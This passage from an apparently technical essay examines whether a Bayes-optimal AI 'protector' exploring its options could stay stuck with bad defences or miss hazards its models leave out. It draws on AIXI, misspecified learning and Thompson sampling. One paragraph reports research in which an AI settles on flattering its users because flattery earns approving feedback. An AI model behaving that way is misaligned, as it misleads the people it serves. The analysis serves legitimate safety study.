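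Harrison and colleagues give a numerical example of such a case. The probability of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p on the steep curve and 0.8 − 0.3p on the flat one, so the curves cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy. The best price is about 0.78 if the steep curve is true and 1.33 if the flat one is. A seller who always maximizes expected revenue from the next customer charges more as they assign a higher probability to the flat curve, and charges 1 when that probability is two thirds.

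As the seller's belief approaches two thirds, the seller learns less from each customer. At a probability of 0.60, the seller charges 0.963, and the next customer's decision moves the probability to either 0.590 or 0.611. At 0.65, the price is 0.990, and the probability moves only to 0.647 or 0.653. Each decision multiplies the distance to two thirds by about 1.16 or 0.84, with nearly equal chances. A step away and a step back together leave 1.16 × 0.84, or about 0.974, of the original distance, so the belief tends to drift towards two thirds. Loertscher and McLennan (2012), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, call this a probabilistic ratchet effect.

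A seller whose belief starts at one half can never get past two thirds, because the steps shrink too quickly, so the belief must end at either zero or two thirds. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals the present one, so the probability of ending at two thirds is 75 per cent. If the flat curve is true, the belief is certain to end at two thirds, and the seller earns 0.5 per customer in the long run when 0.533 was possible.

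This seller is short-sighted, but McLennan showed that the same thing can happen under an optimal policy when the discount factor is positive. Loertscher and McLennan extend the result to any finite number of hypotheses. They give conditions under which the optimal policy for a slightly patient agent stays so close to the short-sighted one that the ratchet still works.

However, their theorem covers only sufficiently small discount factors. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in a longer version of *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, note that almost uninformative actions are generally suboptimal when the discount factor is close to 1. The pricing example shows why. At the critical belief, charging 0.9 instead of 1 costs only 1 per cent of expected revenue, and the probability of a sale is then 0.59 on one curve and 0.53 on the other. A patient seller would give up that revenue to find out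 which curve is true. Harrison and colleagues prove that even a nearly short-sighted seller can do very well by avoiding uninformative prices. Under two such modified policies, the expected loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

So the theorem is weak evidence about a protector that plans for thousands of years, but two of Loertscher and McLennan's observations apply more widely. They expect uninformative actions to be typical in models where each period has only two possible outcomes, and to arise only by coincidence in other models. A protector that records only whether a catastrophe occurred has just two outcomes to learn from. They also consider an agent that must repeat one action for a long time before it can change it. By then, the only hypotheses left are those that fit the record of that action, so repeating it does little to distinguish between them. After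 a century with one defence, a protector's remaining hypotheses would predict similar results for that defence but might predict different results for every alternative.

### Options that improve with practice

None of these examples includes the effect of practice, which Denrell and Le Mens (2020) examine in *Revisiting the competency trap*. They compare options that have the same expected value but change differently with practice. Some start with high payoffs that fall, while others start low and improve. They find that even a rational, foresighted learner that optimally balances exploration and exploitation comes to prefer the options that start high. Denrell calls this a rational competency trap.

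They attribute the bias to an asymmetry in how the learner corrects its errors. If an option starts well and then declines, the learner is still using it and notices. If an option starts badly and would have improved, the learner may leave before it finds out. The rule for practice from the previous section shows roughly when this happens. With the payoffs used there, n periods of practice are worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds γ⁻ⁿ − 1. Suppose one in five options that start badly would become excellent after 20 more periods. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 22 per cent, so an optimal learner drops all of them, including the fifth that would have become excellent. With γ = 0.999, the threshold is only 2 per cent, so the learner keeps practising.

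*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives a simpler model of why low first impressions are corrected less than high ones. A learner takes two samples from an option whose payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the samples average above zero, the learner takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. A first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6 in expectation after the ten new samples, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after the single new one. The final estimate is −0.141 on average, and about 59 per cent of learners end up with an estimate below zero.

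A Bayesian learner accounts for how small its sample is, and Denrell proves that the beliefs of such learners are correct on average across the population. But if the prior and the payoffs are both normally distributed, and learners sample more when their first impression is good, most of them still end up with a belief below the prior average, while a minority with high estimates balances them out. A protector is a single learner, so it would more likely than not be in the pessimistic majority. The effect shrinks as a learner takes more samples, so it matters most for defences that a protector has hardly tried.

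Denrell also gives a less technical account in Warwick Business School's *The fading Kodak logo*. The simulated options could start well or badly and then either stay the same or reverse. Over thousands of runs, the learning algorithms fell into the competency trap, even when they knew that the alternative would start badly and improve. That can't be true at every discount factor, because in the small MDP in the opening section, an agent that is sure of the improvement switches whenever γ is above 0.944.

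Denrell concludes from these simulations that falling into the trap is the right choice for a company, and that only an irrational faith in persistence would avoid it. The example is Kodak, which invented the digital camera in 1975 and in 1981 estimated that it had ten years before digital took over from film. The estimate was fairly accurate, yet the company went bankrupt in 2012. Denrell asks what happened to the firms that invested heavily in digital cameras too early, since business historians tend to overlook them.

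Kodak's bankruptcy did not deprive the world of digital cameras, because its rivals had been perfecting them. A sole protector would have no rivals to do this, so it would have more reason than Kodak had to persist with methods that start badly. It still wouldn't know which of them would eventually improve.

### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

In the cases so far, an option looks bad because of early results or modest prospects. A bad enough prior can stop a learner from experimenting at all, even if the prior gives some probability to every world a computer could simulate.

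The standard example of an agent with such a broad prior is AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Its hypothesis space contains, roughly, every computable environment. In one common version, its prior gives each environment a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal of general intelligence.

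A prior of this sort is called universal because it includes every computable environment. The length of a program depends on the programming language, or formally on the choice of a universal Turing machine. This choice hardly matters when the task is only to predict a computable sequence, because it changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that there is no similar guarantee for AIXI, whose actions determine what evidence it receives. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but generally not the rewards of actions it never takes.

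They demonstrate the problem with a "dogmatic prior". They start with any computable policy π, such as never changing the present defence, and any universal prior, whose predictions they write as ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, it enters a state they call hell, where it receives zero reward forever. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. It is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

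While the agent follows π, both ν and ξ predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change the balance between them. The probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and that of ξ at ε/(1 + ε). Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that the value of any policy lies between 0 and 1. Deviating is worth nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise. As long as following π has an expected value above ε under ξ, this gives

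value of following π > ε > ε/(1 + ε) ≥ value of deviating.

The agent follows π because it is almost certain that anything else leads to permanent ruin, and following π never tests that belief. With ε = 0.01, it puts the probability of ruin at about 99 per cent, so it expects a deviation to be worth at most 0.0099. It would keep to a policy worth 0.02 even if another action would actually bring the maximum of 1. It deviates only if the value it expects from π falls close to zero.

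The discount factor does not appear in the inequality, so making the agent more patient does not help. Under the dogmatic prior, a failed experiment loses the agent all future reward, not just one period's.

Leike and Hutter also prove that for every computable policy, good or bad, there is a universal prior under which AIXI performs almost exactly as well as that policy in every environment. People could therefore infer almost nothing about a protector's performance from knowing that it was Bayes-optimal under some universal prior.

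These priors are deliberately perverse, and nobody has shown that a protector would have one. But a protector might well suspect that its present defence is the only thing preventing an unseen catastrophe, and a century without a catastrophe would be no evidence against this. When things are already going well, even a weak suspicion can be enough to deter it from changing policy. If the present policy has a value of 0.90 and an alternative might raise it to 0.91, a probability of just over 1 per cent that the change would be fatal is enough to rule it out. Such caution may be sensible, but the protector has no safe way of learning whether it is.

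### Are these outcomes mistakes?

A defender of Bayes-optimality can accept all of this and still deny that the agent did anything wrong. A protector that abandons a good defence after five net failures knew at the start that this might happen, and it judged correctly that more trials weren't worthwhile. Blaming it afterwards relies on information it didn't have. Denrell makes the same complaint about critics of Kodak.

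This is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but people relying on a protector would care more about whether they were safe. The judgement that more trials aren't worthwhile depends on the discount factor and the prior. With γ = 0.99 per year, a harm a thousand years from now counts for about 1/23,000 of the same harm today, and the people alive then would be unlikely to accept that. The dogmatic prior shows how bad an optimal policy can be when the prior is bad. The protector's optimality is reassuring only if both the discount factor and the prior are right.

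Greater patience is a better answer. Francetich and Kreps prove that in their model, as γ approaches 1, the value of the optimal policy approaches that of a clairvoyant who knows the true probabilities. They compare the optimal policy with an agent that tests on a fixed schedule, as in Robbins's scheme, by carrying every tool at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This agent's average reward approaches the clairvoyant's, even though it runs only 20 tests in the first million periods, and the optimal policy must do at least as well. Similarly, in the noisy-trial example, a very patient protector that starts at even odds abandons a good defence with a probability between about 3(1 − γ) and 6(1 − γ), which falls towards zero as γ approaches 1.

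A protector with a long horizon could therefore make such errors rare. But Francetich and Kreps also observe that, for any fixed discount factor, a strong enough prior will keep the agent with its familiar tool forever. A protector would use one discount factor to judge many defences, some of which would look very unpromising. Even if it judged a thousand good defences separately, starting each at even odds with γ = 0.999, it would wrongly abandon about four. The proof also assumes that the agent can test everything at once without lasting harm, which a protector could not take for granted.

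### Adding exploration to a Bayesian agent

The remaining remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Leike and Hutter say that an extra exploration component can alleviate AIXI's problem, and cite work by Tor Lattimore. His agent, BayesExp, normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. When it expects to learn more than a threshold amount from another policy, it follows that policy for a while, and the threshold shrinks over time. It therefore keeps exploring as long as there is something substantial to learn, whether or not it expects the knowledge to increase its reward.

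Thompson sampling also works in very general settings. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the optimal policy if the true world belongs to a known countable class, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. The world may be only partly observable, and its whole history can matter.

In this setting, an agent using Thompson sampling draws a whole environment from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that environment for a long stretch before drawing again. With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, about one draw in 101 is an environment other than ν. Sooner or later the agent deviates from π, and if no disaster follows, it immediately rules out ν.

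The wait could be extremely long. Suppose each period is a year, γ = 0.999, and the agent keeps each draw until the remaining rewards make up less than 1 per cent of the total. Each draw then lasts about 4,600 years, and the agent needs more than 460,000 years on average to draw anything other than ν. The theorem still holds because it concerns only the limit.

If ν is true, however, the deviation leads to permanent ruin. The guarantee still holds, as RMAX's does, because every policy earns zero in hell. For this reason, Leike's result that regret grows more slowly than time requires the further assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Without that assumption, adding exploration to a protector that never learns can lead it to destroy what it was guarding.

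Exploring more can also be wasteful. Francetich and Kreps simulated several methods with discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99 and found that Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds could do worse than methods that give more weight to short-run costs. Both choose only among options that would be best under some hypothesis, and neither accounts for how badly such an option might do if a different hypothesis is true.

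They can also miss the most useful experiments. Francetich and Kreps imagine a cheap tool that is always worth less than it costs but reveals the exact state of the world. Thompson sampling never chooses it, because it isn't part of the best set of tools under any hypothesis. A protector's drills and measurements are often like this, since a drill may prevent no harm on the day but still show which defence would fail. A sufficiently patient Bayes-optimal agent would run the drill.

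## The case that hazards outside the hypothesis space defeat exploration

In almost all the cases so far, the agent's hypotheses included the better defence, even if its prior made it very unlikely. The third position concerns agents whose hypotheses don't include it. Proponents accept the optimists' theorems but object that an agent uses its own models to decide what is worth exploring, so it has no reason to look for anything those models leave out.

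Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, write down the problem that a forward-looking Bayesian agent solves when all its models may be wrong. With belief μ and discount factor γ, it chooses the action with the highest value of

E[reward now + γ × W(μ′)],

where μ′ is the belief it will hold after seeing the result and W(μ′) is the value of acting optimally from then on. The second term is what makes exploration worthwhile. But E is an average under μ, so the agent considers only the results that its own hypotheses predict, in the proportions they predict. A result that only an unconceived hazard could produce adds nothing to the sum.

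Suppose a test uses up 100 units of value and would reveal, in time to prevent it, a hazard that threatens a trillion units. If the agent gives the hazard a probability of one in a billion, the test is worth 1,000 units and the agent runs it. If the agent gives the hazard zero probability, the test is worth nothing, however high the stakes. Similarly, the Castle Bravo scientists assumed that lithium-7 would contribute nothing, so they had no reason to measure its contribution.

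### Why a zero never rises

For a hypothesis h and evidence y, Bayes' rule is

P(h | y) = P(y | h) × P(h) / P(y).

If P(h) = 0, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero, so P(h | y) = 0 for any evidence y with P(y) > 0. This posterior becomes the prior for the next observation, so the probability of h stays at zero forever.

If every hypothesis rules out what the agent has just seen, P(y) is also zero and the rule gives no answer. The agent then knows that something is wrong but not what. This rarely happens in models with noise, because each hypothesis gives almost any observation some small probability. The agent can therefore explain a strange result as bad luck under one of its hypotheses.

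When there is a continuum of hypotheses, an agent can give the truth probability zero and still learn it. An agent that spreads its belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives each exact value probability zero, yet it learns the bias because it gives positive probability to every small range around the truth. Learning fails when a whole neighbourhood of the truth has probability zero. In models with infinitely many parameters, this can happen unnoticed. Esponda and Pouzo recount examples by Diaconis and Freedman in which a prior seems to cover every possibility but gives no weight to the distributions close enough to the truth to matter.

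### What an agent learns when all its hypotheses are wrong

The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when an agent's hypothesis space lacks the true hypothesis, its beliefs concentrate on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average, over observations that the true world produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis. The combined probability of all clearly worse hypotheses shrinks exponentially as data accumulate.

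In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a coin lands heads half the time, but the agent considers only the values 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the true value are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so the agent comes to believe in 0.6, which has the smallest. If it starts with equal probabilities and sees 100 heads and 100 tails, it thinks 0.6 is about 630,000 times more likely than the next best value, 0.3. A protector's certainty about its model of the world therefore doesn't show that the model is right, because it may only mean that the alternatives it considered were worse.

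When two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent's beliefs never settle. Suppose it is tossing a fair coin and considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the chance of heads. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each tail divides them by three. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the logarithm of the odds is a random walk with no drift, and with probability 1 it swings arbitrarily far in both directions and keeps coming back. The agent is hardly ever undecided. If it starts from even odds, there is about a 96 per cent chance that after 10,000 tosses it is more than 99 per cent sure of one of the wrong values, and it will later become just as sure of the other.

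### Errors that the agent's own data support

A protector's beliefs affect what it does, and what it does determines what it observes, whereas the coin lands the same way whatever the agent believes. Economists call the points where this loop can settle Berk–Nash equilibria, a concept Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives weight only to the hypotheses closest to the data the action itself produces. If the agent's actions converge to one action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

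One example is an overconfident worker whose output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. The worker overestimates their own ability, never revises that estimate, and tries to learn the return. Suppose the true ability is 1, the imagined ability is 2, the true return is 1, and an effort of a reduces the worker's payoff by a²/2. The best effort is then 1, but the worker settles at about 0.618, where output averages 1.618. With a return of 0.618, the worker's model matches this average exactly, because (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 = 1.618, and if the return were 0.618, an effort of 0.618 would be best.

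More data at this level of effort can only confirm the mistake. A long experiment at an effort of 1 would not expose it either, because the worker would explain the average output of 2 by a return of 0.667 and then go back to making too little effort. A protector that overrates its standing defences could go wrong in the same way. It would blame each shortfall on the low value of extra vigilance and so reduce its vigilance further.

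In another example, a buyer names a price and owners decide whether to sell. Suppose the owners' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each item is worth 30 more to the buyer than to its owner. The buyer knows how many owners will sell at any price, but thinks that the items on offer are equally good at every price. At a price of 20, the items sold are worth 40 to the buyer on average. If that were true at every price, 20 would be the best offer, so the buyer keeps making it and gains an average of 4 per offer. An offer of 30 would attract better items, worth 45 on average, and gain 4.5. A protector could make a similar mistake by judging all hidden plots by the ones it catches at its present level of scrutiny. If the better-hidden plots are also more dangerous, it will undervalue closer scrutiny.

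Here the agent draws the wrong conclusion from the action it takes every day. In the previous section, the agent's hypotheses included the truth, and it stayed wrong only about actions it had stopped taking.

More patience doesn't rule such outcomes out. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (2021), Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack prove that, whatever the discount factor, an agent's actions can converge only to a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, an action that maximizes immediate reward under every belief about the closest-fitting hypotheses. An agent keeps experimenting while it sees value in doing so, and it sees none by the time its actions settle. They also show that if an action is strictly the best under all those beliefs, the agent is almost certain to settle on it from some starting beliefs, at any discount factor.

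Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply a related concept to AI systems. In their model, an AI that cannot tell approval from accuracy may settle on flattering its users, because flattery produces the feedback that justifies it. They report that experiments on six families of language models matched these predictions, and conclude that designers should shape what a system can believe as well as what it is rewarded for. Their theorems assume a learner that updates its beliefs roughly by Bayes' rule, so they apply to language models only to the extent that those models learn this way.

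### A seller whom patience harms

Exploration can do harm as well as fail to help, as it did in the examples so far. *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) gives an example of such harm. A seller chooses among three prices, labelled −1, 0 and 1. The seller thinks that profit is either −a(a − 2), called state 1, or −a(a + 2), called state 0, where a is the label of the chosen price. The true profit is −a² − 0.3.

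| Price | Profit in state 1 | Profit in state 0 | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

The best price is 0, but the seller learns nothing from it because both hypotheses predict the same profit there. The other two prices are informative but misleading. When the seller charges 1, profits average −1.3, which is closer to the −3 predicted under state 0 than to the 1 predicted under state 1, so the seller comes to believe in state 0 and switches to −1. At that price, profits also average −1.3, but this is closer to the prediction under state 1, so the seller switches back to 1.

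Whether this ever stops depends on the discount rate r, where a reward after time t counts for e⁻ʳᵗ of its value. A lower r means more patience. Let p be the probability the seller gives to state 1, and σ the size of the noise in profits. If the seller never charges 0, then for p above one half the value of the seller's position, v(p), satisfies

v(p) = 4p − 3 + (16/σ²) × p²(1 − p)² × v″(p)/(2r).

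Here 4p − 3 is the expected profit from charging 1, and the rest is the value of what the seller expects to learn. By symmetry v has zero slope at p = 1/2, and v(1) = 1. Solving the equation gives

v(1/2) = −1 + 2/√(1 + rσ²/2).

At even odds, the alternative is to charge 0 forever, which the seller thinks is worth 0. Experimenting is at least as good when the right-hand side is at least 0, that is, when r ≤ 6/σ².

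With σ = 10, the threshold is r = 0.06, a discount factor of about 0.94 per period. A less patient seller eventually settles permanently on a price of 0 and loses 0.3 per period, the best possible result. A more patient seller alternates between 1 and −1 forever and loses 1.3 per period. With a discount factor of 0.99 and even odds at the start, this seller initially expects an average profit of about 0.63.

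If state 1 were true, patience would help the seller. An impatient seller who started at even odds would charge 0 forever and earn nothing, while a sufficiently patient one would certainly end up charging 1 and earning 1. Fudenberg and colleagues prove more generally that if one of an agent's two hypotheses is true and the best action under each is informative, a patient enough agent always reaches the best action. The optimists' theorem is correct, but the patience it recommends is harmful when the truth lies outside the seller's hypotheses.

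The impatient seller did well by luck, so its success doesn't show that a protector should be impatient. Both hypotheses predict the same profit at a price of 0, so any other result there counts equally against both and leaves the seller's belief unchanged. The impatient seller would therefore keep charging 0 even if doing so lost 100 per period.

A one-armed bandit illustrates the same point at any discount rate. Suppose a protector is sure that its standing defence yields 5 and thinks that a new one yields either 10 or 0. In fact the new one yields 4, and a hazard outside the protector's hypotheses has reduced the standing defence's yield to 1. Since 4 is closer to 0 than to 10, the protector is certain to give up on the new defence eventually. It then collects 1 per period forever, and the poor return never makes it reconsider, because all its hypotheses assign the standing defence the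 same yield.

### Would the seller notice?

A sensible seller would surely become suspicious after changing the price for the hundredth time. With σ = 10, the average profit over 10,000 periods at a price of 1 would be about 17 standard errors from one hypothesis's prediction and 23 from the other's, so any statistician would reject both.

Fudenberg and colleagues have two answers. First, noise could produce any sequence of profits under either hypothesis, so the record is very improbable under the seller's model but does not contradict it. A Bayesian need not reject the model, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. Second, they treat the analysis as a prediction of what happens until the seller stops acting as a pure Bayesian, tests the model and rejects it.

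Under the second answer, an agent that tests its models and replaces those that fail might still escape. Critics of exploration can reply that such tests can reveal a faulty model only after an observation contradicts it. On Nielsen's imaginary planet, where sand can burn, centuries of records without a fire would fit the inhabitants' theory of chemistry perfectly, and the first observation to contradict it would be the spark that set the sand alight.

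### A probability that is merely too low

An agent can also miss something important when it assigns it a very low prior probability rather than zero. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) shows this for Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best. In the paper's example, a safe arm succeeds half the time. A risky arm succeeds either three quarters or one quarter of the time, with equal probability, but the agent, which will play for T rounds, gives the higher rate a probability of only 1/T².

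With T = 1,000, the agent thinks the chance that the risky arm is good is one in a million. It therefore plays that arm with probability one in a million each round, and has only about a one in a thousand chance of ever playing it. If the arm is good, the agent loses about a quarter of a success per round from start to finish. A longer horizon doesn't help if the prior falls along with it, so the average regret per round never approaches zero in this family of problems.

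This does not contradict the usual guarantees for Thompson sampling, which hold for a fixed prior as the horizon grows. An agent with a fixed prior of one in a million will eventually try the arm, but only after a million rounds on average.

Cai and colleagues also prove that a wrong prior adds at most √(K × D/2) to the regret per round, where K is the number of arms and D is the divergence of the agent's prior from the true frequencies. A protector whose prior is only slightly wrong therefore adds little regret. If two arms are each good half the time and the prior puts that chance at 43 per cent, the added regret is at most 0.1. If the prior puts it at one in a million, the bound is about 2.5, which is useless because no agent can lose more than 1 in a round. If the prior gives zero probability to something that occurs, D and the bound are both infinite.

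A protector can't avoid this problem by taking every possibility seriously. Cai and colleagues point out that when an agent has many possible actions and little time, it does well because it ignores the unpromising ones.

### What reinforcement learning leaves out

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) give the broadest version of the third position in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. They use the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which people can measure with probabilities, and uncertainty, which they can't. They argue that machine learning handles risk well but barely addresses uncertainty because of how the field formulates its problems.

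Reinforcement learning usually looks for the best policy in a fixed MDP and assumes that the agent will later act in the same world it trained in. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in many ways, such as training agents to withstand disturbances or training them on a family of tasks so that they learn how to learn. But Lehman and colleagues argue that somebody must still specify the disturbances or the tasks beforehand. An agent trained on a fixed family of tasks learns to recognize which task it is facing and then applies a solution it has already practised. Its training doesn't reward it for handling a task its designers never imagined. Bayesian methods have the same limitation, because somebody must define the hypotheses first.

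They add that optimizing against listed dangers can increase exposure to unlisted ones. An airline that plans only for normal flights will see little benefit in spare fuel, yet spare fuel helps in many emergencies that nobody has listed. A very capable optimizer would remove this kind of slack more thoroughly than people do. This is the most practical part of the argument for a protector, because it concerns the everyday decisions of an agent that follows its models exactly.

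Lehman and colleagues ask how a caveman could have estimated the year the graphics processor would be invented. They also quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who observe that to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is already to invent it. Some economists deny that such cases involve anything beyond ordinary probability. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they gave a probability to every conceivable event, but this doesn't cover the events in dispute, which people cannot yet conceive of.

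Lehman and colleagues contrast machine learning with biological evolution, which has no model of the future yet produces organisms that cope with conditions their ancestors never met. Zebra mussels, for example, spread rapidly after reaching the Great Lakes of North America in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. The researchers attribute this robustness to four things that work together: a search space open enough to allow almost any design, constant diversification, organisms that create new problems for one another, and a filter that removes whatever fails to persist. They call this "diversify-and-filter", and they call machine learning's approach "anticipate-and-train".

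The comparison is less favourable to evolution than it looks, because people notice the species that thrive in a new place and not the ones that die in the ballast tank. Lehman and colleagues themselves note that trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years before they went extinct. Evolution as a whole survives such losses because it has many lineages, and extinction filters out the fragile ones. A protector with one civilization to guard cannot subject it to that filter. It could maintain a variety of defences and societies, as Bostrom suggests for a singleton, but this would help only against hazards that some of them would survive.

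Lehman and colleagues are careful not to overclaim. They don't recommend ordinary evolutionary algorithms, which usually converge on a single solution and so lack the diversity the researchers admire. They acknowledge that language models are useful in many situations nobody planned for, and that the models are trained on a great deal of text about how people handle the unknown. The failures they list are weak evidence about current systems because all come from systems of 2024 and earlier. The researchers also leave open whether a better formalism could handle unknown unknowns. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) proposes one, with a regret bound, for an agent that comes across new states over time.

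### No guarantee, but no certain failure

According to the optimists' theorems, a patient, optimal explorer will do well if its hypotheses include the truth. The patient seller is a counterexample to the claim without that condition, so the condition can't simply be dropped. Therefore, no theorem can guarantee that optimal exploration alone will protect an agent from hazards outside its hypothesis space.

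Such an agent need not fail. The critics' proof that Bayes' rule never raises a zero probability concerns what an agent believes, but whether the agent comes to harm also depends on what it does, and it may do the right thing for another reason. A protector that stores food against volcanic eruptions is also better prepared for crop diseases it has never imagined. Many wrong models are also harmless because their errors never change a decision. The seller's model was harmful because every informative price produced evidence for the wrong alternative, and Fudenberg and colleagues chose the numbers to make this happen.

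The radical claim that unknown unknowns defeat every formal exploration strategy is also broader than these results support, because they cover only Bayesian agents with a fixed set of hypotheses. An agent could instead add hypotheses when its models fail. It could also maximize the worst outcome over a range of possibilities, as in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), though someone would still have to choose that range.

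The critics do establish that a protector can't use its own models to work out how much danger it faces from hazards those models omit. It can estimate the chance that a known defence will fail and calculate whether another test of that defence is worth the resources. For a hazard it has not conceived of, both calculations return zero, whether or not the hazard exists.

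## The reply that the hypothesis space can be widened or repaired

Those calculations return zero because the agent works from a fixed list of hypotheses and the hazard isn't on it. Defenders of formal exploration reply that a superintelligence could start with a vastly longer list, drop a model that predicts badly, or choose defences that hold up even if its models are somewhat wrong. They add that a wrong model often does no harm.

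### Starting with every computable world

The most ambitious version of the reply is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing the observations, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, as in AIXI's prior. Leike points out that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and that there is no evidence that the universe is not computable. If the universe is computable, every real hazard appears in at least one of these programs, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

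This does answer the objection about zeros. Take the previous section's test, which used up 100 units and would reveal a hazard that threatened a trillion. Suppose that describing the hazard takes 33 more bits than describing the same world without it. Its probability is then 2⁻³³, or about 1 in 8.6 billion, so the test is worth about 116 units and the agent runs it. But there are also 8.6 billion strings of 33 bits. If each described a hazard with its own test, the prior would give the real hazard no more weight than the others, and running all the tests would use up 860 billion units, nearly as much as the protector stands to lose.

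Evidence can single out the true program quite efficiently. Suppose the observations form a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictor always names the symbol it considers more likely. Whenever it is wrong, it had given the actual symbol a probability of at most one half, so each error at least halves the probability it gave to the whole sequence so far. If the true program is n bits long, that probability can never fall below the program's weight, 2⁻ⁿ. The predictor therefore makes at most n errors, however long the sequence, or at most 1,000 if a 1,000-bit program describes the world. Leike's general formula gives a slightly looser bound of about 1.4n.

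In a world with randomness, even someone who knows the true probabilities makes errors. If that person makes E errors on average, Leike's bound on the predictor's expected extra errors is

n ln 4 + √(2En ln 16).

With n = 1,000 and a million unavoidable errors, this comes to about 76,000 extra ones, or less than 8 per cent.

However, the bound limits only the number of errors, not when they happen or how much harm they do, and a protector might not survive one of them. A badly chosen programming language can also make n much larger. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so any real protector would need an approximation that leaves some programs out.

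More basically, the bound covers only what the agent observes, and the dogmatic prior works because of this limit. If two programs make the same predictions about a protector's present defences but different predictions about the alternatives, nothing the protector observes while it keeps those defences can change the odds between them.

### A predictor inside its own world

Solomonoff's list also leaves out worlds that contain a perfect Solomonoff predictor, because no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. A weaker, computable predictor has a similar problem with opponents who can compute as much as it can. For any predictor, Leike constructs a sequence in which the next symbol is always the one the predictor considers less likely. The predictor is wrong at every step, although anyone who knew the rule would always be right. An enemy able to simulate a protector could do the same by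 always attacking where the protector least expected it.

Game theorists met the same difficulty in the 1990s. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) starts from Kalai and Lehrer's result that a Bayesian player learns to predict its opponents if its prior gives some probability to the strategies they use. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. But the opponents may be Bayesian players too, with beliefs about the first player. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who use that class as their hypothesis space.

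Small classes that contain a grain of truth are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. It contains a grain of truth because a Bayesian player who considers only these strategies ends up using one of them. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, it no longer contains the best response. For over twenty years, theorists proved mostly impossibility results about larger classes.

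Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, even programs that use the device itself. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check which of its own two possible outputs is more likely, and then gives the other one. Any definite answer would be false. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program gives each output half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

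They use such an oracle to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. They also prove that players who use Thompson sampling converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium without knowing the game or their opponents. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount if only that player changed strategy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated way to place the agent inside its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) solves the problem for a related agent, both with these oracles and with a variant it introduces.

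This answers the claim that an agent can never have true hypotheses about a world that includes it. But the construction is only limit-computable, which means a program can produce approximations that converge to it but gives no bound on the error of the current one. An equilibrium also need not be safe. In Leike's version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating forever and defecting forever are both equilibria, and two players may settle on either.

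### Testing a model and replacing it

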